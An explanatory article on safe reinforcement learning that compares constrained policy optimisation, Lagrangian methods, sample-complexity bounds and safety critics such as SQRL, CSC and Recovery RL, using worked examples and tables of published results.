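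ActSafe broke no safety limits during ten episodes of exploration in each of two small simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. A version that used the model's average prediction, with no allowance for error, broke the limits. Because it was more cautious, ActSafe ended with less reward than the unsafe versions.

Tasks with camera images required neural networks in place of Gaussian processes. Because As and colleagues consider it impractical to keep an untrained network safe, they gave every method 200,000 steps of experience (equivalent to 200 full episodes, or 4% of the training data) in which unsafe behaviour carried no penalty. ActSafe then violated the constraint much less than earlier methods. However, the constraint was a budget of 25 per episode, so a policy could meet it and still hit obstacles.

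As and colleagues also removed the intermediate rewards from three of these tasks, so the robot earned a reward only at or near its target. ActSafe did far better than an agent that simply pursued the reward, but it exceeded the budget once. Its expansion phase helps here because it needs no reward to guide it.

Finding the worst plausible model exactly is usually intractable, so the practical version of ActSafe uses an approximation that its proof does not cover. Vignola and colleagues instead draw a limited number of random models and require the policy to meet a slightly stricter budget in all of them. With enough draws, at least one model is very likely to be close to the true dynamics, and the stricter budget makes up for the remaining difference. Their method, SBSRL, optimizes for reward from the start and explores deliberately only when running the policy that looks best would yield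 too little information. The theory requires a starting policy that stays below the budget by some margin under all dynamics consistent with prior knowledge.

With 30 sampled models, SBSRL stayed within its limits in every training episode on the pendulum and cart tasks and came close to the best possible reward. The main experiments used a faster sampling method that the proof does not cover. Vignola and colleagues also tested a version with five neural networks, which has no guarantee, on a remote-controlled race car. They first collected 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps per second, using a policy that was safe but slow to succeed. The car then learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It earned more reward than the starting policy and stayed within its safety limit, which allowed light contact with the tyres that served as obstacles.

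The method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) needs less in advance, just a definition of failure and some initial data. The agent learns a filter that changes any action likely to lead to failure or to a state where its model is unreliable. As data accumulate, the model becomes reliable in more places and the filter permits more actions. In simulations of a cart with a pole and a walking robot, the method cut failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established methods. The agent's safety depends on the model's accuracy, and the method doesn't guarantee zero failures.

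### When the reward lies outside the safe set

A safe set can grow only through policies that are themselves safe. Suppose the rover's goal is on a plateau across a ravine. Driving on the plateau is safe, but every route to it crosses ground the rover can't certify as safe. Vignola and colleagues' theorem therefore guarantees a near-optimal policy only among those the agent can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe changes. ActSafe's guarantee has a similar limit.

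With a sparse reward, such a guarantee can hold without being useful. If no policy in the reachable set ever earns a reward, the best return in the set is 0, and standing still is as good as any other policy in it. The rover's data also can't show that the task is impossible, because none of it comes from the plateau. More exploration won't help once the rover has certified everything it can.

The designer can then supply new knowledge, such as a demonstration of a safe crossing or a starting policy for the far side. Sometimes only the safety margin that the algorithm adds to the budget separates the two regions, and better data or more sampled models can shrink that margin until the regions join. The remaining option is to accept some risk. In the earlier invented task, careful exploration failed when it made success too rare. Here, without one of these changes, the probability of success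 is zero, so no number of episodes is enough.

### How much data the theory requires

Researchers have worked out how the amount of data grows in CMDPs with a limited number of states. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) considers an agent that learns by acting, with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Its final policy may fall short of the best return by at most ε. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

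- SAH³/ε² if the final policy may exceed the budget by a small amount
- SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it must stay within the budget

The first bound grows at the same rate as the minimum for a problem with no constraint, so adding a constraint requires almost no extra data if small violations are allowed. Strict satisfaction multiplies the bound by (H/ζ)², where ζ, the feasible margin, is the budget minus the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. The table shows this factor for episodes of 100 steps and a budget of 10 unsafe steps.

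| Lowest achievable average cost | Feasible margin ζ | Increase in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 times |
| 5 | 5 | 400 times |
| 9 | 1 | 10,000 times |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 times |

The increase comes from errors in the estimated cost. To be sure of meeting the real budget, the algorithm has to aim for a budget that is lower by Δ. It can lower the average cost by Δ if it uses the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes, where ζ is the margin. If Δ is 0.1, that means 1% of episodes when the margin is 10, but every episode when the margin is 0.1.

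If the agent can earn 1 per step, each of those episodes may lose up to H in reward. The average loss can therefore reach HΔ/ζ, so Δ must be at most εζ/H to keep the loss below ε. The cost estimates must be equally accurate. The data needed grow with the inverse square of the permitted error, so replacing ε with εζ/H gives the extra factor of (H/ζ)². *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which studies average reward per step, likewise lowers the budget by an amount proportional to εζ.

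No algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves a lower bound with the same dependence on ζ for problems with discounted rewards.

"Strict" refers only to the policy at the end of training. For example, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) requires the returned policy to meet every constraint. Its algorithm learns from a simulator that can produce a sample from any state.

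The bounds also don't cover the strictest requirement, a budget of zero. If costs can't be negative, no policy can be below that budget, so ζ is 0 and the strict bound is infinite. Zero cost may still be attainable, but an algorithm can't reach it by estimating average costs and leaving room for error. It needs additional structure, such as the smooth safety value in SafeMDP.

### Checking a finished policy

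Even if a policy looks safe after training, showing that it rarely fails takes a lot of data. If it fails in a share p of episodes and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes takes 2,995 independent episodes without a failure. A tester who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs more episodes.

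| Failure rate to rule out | Episodes needed with no failures | Episodes needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

Good policies can fail this test. A policy that fails on average once in 10,000 episodes, a tenth of the 1-in-1,000 standard, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 episodes.

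Published experiments are usually much smaller. As and colleagues estimated average reward and cost from 50 episodes after each round of training. Fifty episodes can be enough to estimate an average, but a failure that occurs once in 1,000 episodes has only a 5% chance of appearing in them. The race car drove 225 learning episodes across its three runs. Even if none had gone over budget and all had used the same policy, they would rule out only failure rates above about 1.3%.

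The policy must also stay fixed during the test, because results for one version are weak evidence about the next. Testing many versions and keeping one that passes also makes the result less reliable. If 20 policies each fail on average once in 1,000 episodes, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes 3,000 episodes without a failure.

Finally, the test episodes must resemble the conditions in which the policy will operate. Testing on a physical robot may cause accidents, since a policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes will fail an average of three times in 3,000. Testing in a simulator avoids those accidents, but the measured failure rate applies only to the simulator.

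## How does constrained policy optimisation work, and does it violate its constraint while learning?

Constrained policy optimisation tries to keep the average cost within a budget. This is an easier target than avoiding every violation, so it needs less prior knowledge of the danger than methods that try to do that. It works with neural-network policies and requires no model of the environment. However, the agent often exceeds the budget during training, and even a policy that stays within the budget can cause violations.

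### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method charges the agent a price λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost above the budget. Its objective is:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The algorithm searches for the policy that maximises L and the multiplier λ that minimises it. If a policy is over budget, C(π) − d is positive, and raising λ lowers L without limit. If the policy is under budget, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest return among those within the budget.

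Suppose an agent faces the same decision again and again. A risky action pays 1 and causes a violation 30% of the time, while a safe action pays 0.2 and never causes one. The budget is 0.1 violations per decision. If the agent takes the risky action with probability x, its average reward is 0.2 + 0.8x and its average cost is 0.3x. The budget requires 0.3x ≤ 0.1, so the best x is one third, with an average reward of 0.47. The Lagrangian gives the same answer:

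L = 0.2 + 0.8x − λ(0.3x − 0.1) = 0.2 + 0.1λ + (0.8 − 0.3λ)x

The coefficient of x is zero when λ is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. This value of λ equals the extra reward the risky action earns per violation.

| Multiplier λ | Best probability of the risky action | Average reward | Violations per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.67 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Exactly 2.67 | any value is equally good | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.3 |
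| Above 2.67 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

At the optimum, the agent still causes about 100 violations in every 1,000 decisions, and the constraint is satisfied.

The table also shows how sensitive the agent is to the size of a fixed penalty. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports similar sensitivity in a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

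### Why the cost overshoots

Nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it after each round of experience, with a learning rate α:

new λ = max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d))

Let λ start at 0 and α be 1, and suppose the agent always takes the best action for the current λ. The risky action has a cost 0.2 above the budget, so λ rises by 0.2 per round, and the agent takes the risky action for 14 rounds before λ passes 2.67. With 1,000 decisions per round, that makes about 4,200 violations, three times what the budget allows. The agent then takes the safe action, and λ falls by 0.1 per round until the risky action becomes the better choice again after two rounds. From then on, the agent alternates between one risky round and two safe ones. The average cost over this cycle is exactly 0.1, but no single policy in it has that cost.

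A real policy changes gradually, which adds another delay. The multiplier keeps rising while the policy's cost falls back towards the budget, so the policy becomes too cautious. The multiplier then falls, and the cost climbs again.

Starting the multiplier λ at 1,000 kept the agent within the constraint in Achiam and colleagues' simplest tasks, but could greatly reduce its return. The right multiplier can also change when the agent learns something new. Their four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, around iteration 350. Its cost then jumped because the multiplier could not rise fast enough.

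Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard engineering technique for keeping a quantity near a target, can reduce these swings. The ordinary update uses only the integral part. It makes λ a running total of past excesses, which takes many rounds to build up and many more to unwind. PID control adds two terms:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × latest rise in cost)

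The proportional term raises the multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds the budget and stops doing so when the excess ends. The derivative term can act earlier because it responds to a rising cost. If K_D is 10 and the cost rises from 0.05 to 0.09, this term adds 0.4 to the multiplier while the cost is still below the budget of 0.1.

The measured benefit of PID multipliers is modest. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) tested ordinary and PID multipliers with two learning algorithms on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, using a cost budget of 25. After training, the average cost exceeded the budget in seven of the 16 combinations of task and algorithm with ordinary multipliers, and in five with PID multipliers. The worst average cost differed more, at 195 with an ordinary multiplier and 34 with PID. These results do not show how many violations PID control prevents during training.

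### One step of Constrained Policy Optimization

The algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced, usually called CPO, does not wait for a multiplier to build up. It calculates a new one from scratch at every update:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records a batch of trajectories.
2. CPO estimates the reward advantage of each action, meaning how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average action in the same state. It estimates a cost advantage in the same way.
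3. It uses the advantages to predict the return and cost of similar policies. The predicted cost is the current cost plus 1/(1 − γ) times the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. This prediction is called a surrogate, because it averages over the states that the old policy visited. The new policy may visit others.
4. It replaces both surrogates with straight-line approximations. It then finds the change to the policy that promises the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within the budget. The change must also stay inside a trust region, which caps the average shift in action probabilities at a size δ.
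5. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the budget, CPO ignores the reward and takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost.
6. It shortens the step if necessary, until the surrogates confirm that the new policy meets the limits.

In the two-action example, suppose the trust region allows x to change by 0.05 per update. An agent that starts at x = 0.2 moves to 0.25 and 0.30, then stops at 0.333, where it has used up the budget. An agent that starts at 0.9 can't reach a policy within the budget in one update, so it takes recovery steps and runs 12 over-budget policies before it gets to 0.333. CPO therefore works best when the first policy is already safe.

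*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) replaces the recovery step. The method first improves the reward within the trust region, ignoring the cost, and then moves to the nearest policy that appears to meet the budget. From x = 0.9, it would go to 0.95 and then to 0.333. This long jump works here because the cost is exactly proportional to x. With a neural network, a straight-line prediction becomes less reliable further from the current policy, and the worst-case bound that Yang and colleagues prove grows with the current violation. Across two robot tasks and two traffic-management tasks, they report less than a third of the constraint violation of earlier methods and about 15% more reward.

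### What the worst-case bound is worth

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far a single CPO update can exceed the budget:

C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest magnitude, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. A smaller trust region tightens the bound, but a discount factor close to 1 greatly loosens it. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the bound allows the policy to exceed the budget by 1,400. If each unsafe step costs 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100 anyway, so the bound rules out nothing. Cutting the permitted excess to 5 with the same ε would require a δ almost 80,000 times smaller. Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that provably never breaks the constraint, but they use a trust region instead because the guaranteed steps would be too small to be practical.

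The proof also assumes that CPO solves the surrogate problem exactly, but in practice it uses linear approximations and estimates everything from a limited batch. If the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 25, which is typical of the navigation tasks that Liu and colleagues tested, the average of 20 episodes has a standard error of 5.6. A policy with a true average cost of 30 can then easily appear to meet a budget of 25.

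To allow for such errors, Achiam and colleagues added an extra term to the cost in most of their tasks. A learned model predicts the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state, and the agent incurs a cost for this probability as well as for actual violations. The extra term offset almost all of the approximation error and warned the agent before a violation occurred. CPO kept the cost, including this term, close to its limit in all their tasks. The Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot the limit during training, although its final policies usually met the constraint.

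### Later tests of CPO

Ray and colleagues created Safety Gym because they expected developers to move training from simulators to the real world. According to Packt Hub, a technology news site, the suite contained 18 environments for safe exploration and nine more for checking task performance without safety requirements.

CPO has done less well on the newer Safety Gymnasium than in its original tests. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, its final policies exceeded the budget of 25 in six of eight tasks. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) compares CPO with a Lagrangian version of PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, and with the paper's own method, CCPO. The table shows the violation rate and the return over the last 10% of training, averaged over five runs.

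| Task | CPO | Lagrangian PPO | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 50.2% / 22.4 | 46.5% / 19.3 | 4.9% / 23.7 |
| CarGoal | 46.9% / 12.7 | 48.5% / 25.8 | 0.5% / 28.6 |
| DoggoGoal | 4.8% / 25.7 | 3.3% / 21.9 | 0.3% / 25.1 |
| RacecarGoal | 26.1% / 17.7 | 17.6% / 3.3 | 4.5% / 13.9 |

CPO had a higher violation rate than Lagrangian PPO in three of the four tasks, and a higher return in three. CCPO leads partly because it is designed to reduce the risk of any violation, while the other two are designed only to keep the average cost within a limit.

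CCPO learns a risk value for each state. In the simplest case, where outcomes are certain and a state is either safe or unsafe, the risk is γᴺ if the first violation is N steps away. With γ = 0.99, the risk is 0.37 at 100 steps before a violation and 0.90 at ten steps, so the agent can learn from states well before the violation.

At each update, CCPO calculates one direction that raises the return and another that lowers the risk. If they conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other, then combines what remains. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the return rises fastest along (3, 0), and the risk falls fastest along (−0.6, 0.8). Adding the two gives (2.4, 0.8), which increases the risk because the reward direction is so much longer. CCPO's combination is (0.48, 0.96), which raises the return and lowers the risk.

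Hao and colleagues prove that every such update raises the return and lowers the risk if the step is small and the directions are exact. In practice, the directions are estimated from a batch, so they are not exact. Even with exact directions, an agent that starts with a dangerous policy would become safer gradually, and it would have to run all the dangerous policies in between.

### Limiting bad episodes instead of the average

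Other successors of CPO keep its update but replace the average-cost constraint. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the highest cost at any single step. Their algorithm, ASCPO, tracks the highest cost so far and counts only the amount by which a new step exceeds it. If four steps have costs of 1, 3, 2 and 5, the counted amounts are 1, 2, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum of 5. This turns the maximum into a sum, which the mathematics of CPO can handle.

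SCPO limits the average of each episode's highest single-step cost, so a few episodes can still be far worse. Its successor, ASCPO, requires that average plus k times the variance to stay below the limit, and a larger k makes a violation less likely. Zhao and colleagues present this as a high-probability guarantee that needs no knowledge of the dynamics, but the algorithm still has to estimate the average and variance from experience.

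Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds the budget. An algorithm could simply count such episodes, but if the limit is 2%, a batch of 100 will contain only about two of them. Their method, Canary, uses the costs of all the episodes instead. If μ is the average total cost and σ its standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality states that, for μ below d:

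chance of exceeding the budget ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²)

The budget must be at least seven standard deviations above the average cost to guarantee that the chance of exceeding it is at most 2%. About two would be enough for a normal distribution, but the costs in these experiments were far from normally distributed. In EcoAnt, a task in which a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery, the budget was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the average after training. A normal distribution would put the chance of exceeding it at around one in a billion, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

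Tangri and Calliess set a limit of 2% and trained each method 30 times per task. They compared Canary with CPO, which counted the episodes over budget, and with CVaR-CPO, which limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes. The results cover the second half of training.

| Task | Method | Episodes over budget | Runs that met the 2% limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
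| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

Canary was the most reliable of the three methods, though it tied with CVaR-CPO in PointGoal, and it earned the lowest return in every task. None of its runs in EcoAnt or PointGoal settled on a policy that met the seven-standard-deviation condition. Most of these runs still met the 2% limit because Cantelli's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution of costs.

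The first half of training was less safe. In a separate test on IcyLake, a small grid with icy tiles to avoid, the share of episodes over budget stayed near 35% for a while before falling. Tangri and Calliess also prove a worst-case bound for violations during training, but it omits estimation errors and, like CPO's bound, becomes looser as the discount factor approaches 1.

### What the methods need

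All of these algorithms need a cost at every step, although the cost function can be learned from human labels instead of written by hand. Canary's estimates are more stable than a simple count only if far more episodes incur some cost than exceed the budget. If an agent almost never incurs any cost until a rare disaster, Canary gets as little information as the other methods do.

The on-policy algorithms also need a lot of new data. CPO's predictions hold only near the policy that produced the data, so it collects a new batch for every update. Liu and colleagues trained it for 1 million steps on some tasks and 3 million on others, and its results were still improving on several tasks when training ended. Three million steps is 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, so an agent with a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode could take 75,000 unsafe steps during training without exceeding its average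 budget.

Off-policy algorithms need less new experience because they store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. SGPC, an off-policy method developed by Liu and colleagues, tries small random changes to the policy's action during each update. It uses a learned cost estimate to choose a nearby action that looks safer, then moves the policy towards that action. A second multiplier controls the strength of this correction. This multiplier does not fall when the policy returns to within its cost budget, which reduces the swings of the ordinary Lagrangian method.

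After 3 million steps on PointGoal, one version of SGPC had a return of 25.6, compared with 7.1 for CPO. On CarGoal the returns were 31.8 and 12.1. Both versions of SGPC kept their average cost within the budget on all eight tasks, but the corrections apply only to the policy update and do not stop the agent from taking an unsafe action during training. If most of the stored experience comes from unsafe behaviour, the reward estimates may be unreliable once the policy becomes safe.

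Finally, the agent has to find rewards often enough to learn from them. If no episode in a batch succeeds, every action appears equally good for the task, and CPO has no direction in which to improve the return. When 1 episode in 1,000 succeeds, a batch of 20 has a 98% chance of containing no success. Without successes, a Lagrangian agent learns only from costs and drifts towards doing nothing. An off-policy algorithm can reuse a rare success many times, but it still has to find the first one. Constrained optimisers therefore often fail on long tasks with sparse rewards.

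## How do safety critics work, and what failures must they see first?

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the probability of future failure after a given action in a given state. The agent can use it to check an action before taking it, whereas a constrained optimiser corrects the policy after a batch of experience, when the agent has already taken the unsafe actions. The only safety signal the critic needs is the failure indicator, but it has to learn from examples of failure. These can come from a practice environment, earlier recordings or training itself.

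### How one failure becomes a warning

Srinivasan and colleagues define the critic's score Q with a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of one step in terms of the next:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × average of Q(s′, a′)

Here I(s) is the failure indicator (1 in an unsafe state, 0 elsewhere), s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The score is 1 in an unsafe state and γ times the average score at the next step in any other state. The episode ends at the first failure, so the equation counts each failure once.

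If the pot slips at step 40 because of a poor grip at step 10, and every score starts at 0, the first useful update gives the action at step 39 a score of γ. A later update gives the action at step 38 a score of γ², and further updates on the same recording raise the scores of earlier actions, back to step 10. If the same grip leads to a slip only one time in four, averaging reduces its score to a quarter of what it would be if the grip always led to a slip.

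The discount factor determines how much a future failure raises the critic's scores for earlier actions. The table shows the score of an action that leads to certain failure, and how far ahead a threshold of 0.1 would catch the failure.

| Discount γ | 5 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead | 30 steps ahead | Furthest certain failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | almost 0 | 3 steps |
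| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.00002 | 6 steps |
| 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 229 steps |

Srinivasan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.7 by default. At that setting, an action that makes failure certain in ten steps scores about 0.03, so it passes even a threshold of 0.05. An action with a 4% chance of failure at the next step and no risk after that gets the same score. The poor grip on the pot would score 0.00002, and the critic would reject actions only in the last few steps, when the robot may no longer be able to save the pot.

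A higher discount factor can make the critic's scores too similar to separate good actions from bad ones. If an untrained robot falls within 20 steps whatever it does first, a factor of 0.99 gives every action a score above 0.8. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in navigation tasks, where too high a factor spread the risk so widely that safe and unsafe states became hard to distinguish.

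### Failing first in a practice environment

SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), a method from Srinivasan and colleagues, trains an agent in two phases. In the first, the agent practises an easier task where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator, and learns both a policy and a critic. In the second, it learns the real task while the critic blocks risky actions.

The blocking step is called action masking. The agent draws several candidate actions from its policy, discards those with risk scores above the threshold, and chooses among the rest in proportion to their probabilities under the policy. Suppose the policy chooses grip A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and their risk scores are 0.20, 0.04 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent discards A and chooses B 75% of the time and C 25%. If every candidate is too risky, it takes the least risky one. In the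 experiments, this action usually steadied the robot but earned little reward for the rest of the episode. SQRL also adds a penalty for risk to the policy's training objective, so it learns to propose fewer actions that the mask would discard.

The critic's score for an action also depends on what the agent does afterwards. If the critic learned from the agent's first, almost random attempts, it would rate a careful step as dangerous because reckless ones followed it. SQRL therefore trains the critic mainly on recent episodes in which the mask was already active. During practice it also favours actions just below the threshold, because these give the clearest evidence of where safe behaviour ends.

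The three main experiments took place in simulation:

- In 2D navigation, an agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits. It practised for 50,000 steps.
- A four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second for 500,000 steps, then had to learn to move at 0.4.
- A five-fingered hand practised quarter turns of a cube for 1 million steps, then had to learn turns half as large again without dropping it.

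While learning the new task, the navigation agent fell into the lava about 1% of the time, and the four-legged robot fell over about 5% of the time. On the four-legged task, an ordinary learner that had also practised on the easier task but had no critic fell about three times as often. Neither percentage includes failures during practice. The four-legged robot practised for as many steps as it later spent on the new task, and on a real machine those falls would count too.

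The threshold gives the designer some control over the risk. In the navigation task, a narrow bridge between the two pits led straight to the goal. With a threshold of 0.05 the agent took the long way round, and with 0.2 it crossed the bridge.

### What SQRL's theorem assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove, under four assumptions, that every policy the agent tries on the new task has a discounted failure probability below the threshold. They say they make these assumptions only for the analysis, not in the experiments.

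The first assumption is that the critic gives the true failure probability for every state and action the agent has experienced. A neural network trained on limited data will only approximate these probabilities. At the start of practice, the researchers' critic overestimated the risk so much that it rejected most safe actions. They avoided this by calculating the critic's training targets from the actions of the unmasked policy, although the theory calls for the masked one.

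The second assumption is that an action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold. This assumption excludes small risks, which can add up. Suppose every action carries a 3% risk of immediate failure. With a discount factor of 0.7, a perfectly accurate critic gives every action a score of 0.065, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the mask never intervenes even though the agent has a 60% chance of failing within 30 steps.

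The third assumption is that the practice data cover every state and action the agent meets in the new task. A robot that has only walked at 0.3 metres per second has little experience of the postures it will pass through at 0.4. The easier the practice task, the less likely it is to include the dangers of the real one. Practising the real task would solve this, but it would expose the agent to the dangers that the safer task is meant to avoid.

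The last assumption is that the agent can always avoid failure from a state that isn't yet unsafe. This is false for a robot that has tipped too far to recover, because the indicator stays at 0 until the robot hits the ground.

The experiments are therefore the main evidence for SQRL. In them, SQRL fails far less often than ordinary learning, but they don't test the theorem. A fall rate of 5% is below the default threshold of 0.1, so it could occur whether or not the theorem's assumptions held.

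### Overestimating the risk on purpose

When a designer has neither a practice environment nor recordings, the critic can learn during the task itself. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) take this approach in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, assuming only the failure indicator. They acknowledge that some failures are then unavoidable. Their method, CSC, tries to limit the number by training the critic to overestimate the risk.

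It does so by adding a term to the critic's training objective. The term raises the scores of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers the scores of actions in the stored data. In the simplest case, where each action has its own independent score, one update changes the score by:

α × (policy's frequency / frequency in the data − 1)

With α at 0.5, the value used in the experiments, an action's estimated risk rises by 0.1 if the policy chooses it 20% more often than it appears in the data, and falls by 0.1 if the policy chooses it 20% less often. Since the policy by definition favours the first kind of action, its actions look riskier on average than the data indicate. The exaggeration is greatest where the policy is moving away from what the agent has already tried.

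Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 actions and looks for one that scores below a threshold. The threshold depends on recent failures:

threshold = (1 − γ) × (permitted failure rate − failure rate in the last round)

With a discount factor of 0.99, a permitted rate of 3% and a recent rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate is above 3%, the threshold is negative and no action can pass, so the agent takes the least risky action it has sampled.

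Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how far each update can move the policy, as CPO does. They prove that, with high probability, the new policy's failure probability is at most:

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

χ is the permitted failure rate, ζ the sampling error and Δ the average exaggeration of the cost advantage. The last term is the one in CPO's bound, and the idea is that enough exaggeration cancels it. But ε depends on the new policy, so nobody can calculate it before the update, and the proof uses its largest possible value, 2. At the settings in the paper, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, Δ would then have to exceed 28. The scores can't go above 1, so exaggeration on that scale is out of reach. The actual ε may be much smaller than 2, in which case the bound could hold, but the paper doesn't establish that it was.

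A further theorem limits the total number of failures. If the designer tightens the permitted failure rate on a suitable schedule, the total grows at most with the square root of the amount of experience, so four times as much training would at most double the bound. This result also requires the critic to exaggerate the risk of failure enough.

In five simulated tasks, CSC reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, and its reward was similar or better. Two tasks involved navigating among traps, two involved pushing a block with a robot arm, and one involved a walking robot. The walking task was so hard that every method started it with a controller that could already stand. CPO and a method with 20 critics also brought failures close to zero eventually, but CSC did so much earlier.

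Failures still occurred when the permitted rate was zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to the critic's errors early in training, and the failure rate fell below the permitted level after about 500 episodes. The early episodes are therefore the most dangerous, and even a little data collected before training helps. In the car task, starting with 1,000 examples marked safe or unsafe considerably reduced the failures that followed.

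### Handing control to a recovery policy

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan and colleagues first train the critic on previously collected recordings that include violations, which people can stage under supervision. For the navigation tasks, a simple script placed the agent at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. The recordings should show many different ways of failing, but they don't have to show the task succeeding.

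The method then uses two policies. A task policy is trained to earn reward, without regard to safety. If the critic scores its proposed action above the threshold, a recovery policy, trained only to reduce the critic's score, acts instead. The algorithm then records the outcome as if the proposed action had been taken, so the task policy learns that such proposals don't help it earn reward. For example, if the task policy proposes moving left, but the recovery policy moves right and the agent earns nothing, the algorithm records that moving left earned nothing. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

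The table shows how much data the critic had in advance. The last column gives the share of later violations that happened while the recovery policy was already in control. The first figure is for a recovery policy trained directly against the critic, and the second is for one that plans with a learned model of the environment.

| Task | Recorded transitions | Transitions with a violation | Violations with recovery active |
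|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | almost no violations |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | no violations reported |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% / 86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% / 58% |
| Lifting a block from a group | 20,000 | 363 | 95% / 98% |
| The same with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 55% / 27% |
| Physical robot avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 | 0% / not tested |

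In the maze and the simpler block task, the critic usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation, possibly because it took over too late. With the discount factors and thresholds that Thananjeyan and colleagues chose, even an accurate critic would detect an inevitable failure only two to eight steps ahead. They suggest that the alarm could call a human supervisor instead, though a person would need more warning than that. On the physical robot, a surgical research arm guided by camera images, the critic missed every violation.

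Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by the ratio of successes to violations, adding 1 to each count. *Recovery RL* improved on the next best method by a factor of 2 to 20 in simulation and about 3 on the physical robot, where each method had only three runs. The simulations included SQRL, which used the same critic and recordings. The ratio doesn't count violations in the recordings, which were real collisions for the physical robot.

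In the simpler block task, the method still worked well with 1,000 transitions instead of 20,000. The smaller set contained only about 18 violations, if they were as common as in the full set. Performance fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 transitions and was much worse without pre-training. The transitions were recorded specifically to train the critic and concentrated on the area around the blocks, so 18 violations from ordinary operation might be less useful for training it.

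The block tasks also had a sparse reward, since the agent received −1 at every step until it lifted the block. To make learning feasible, Thananjeyan and colleagues gave every method 1,000 transitions from successful demonstrations. A safety critic can make exploration less dangerous, but it doesn't show the agent where to find the reward.

### When the critic is too cautious

In the cube task, the hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but an ordinary learner without a safety critic eventually turned it better. To turn the cube, the fingers must loosen their grip and let it shift, and these movements resemble those that precede a drop. A critic trained only on quarter turns could easily score larger turns as too dangerous.

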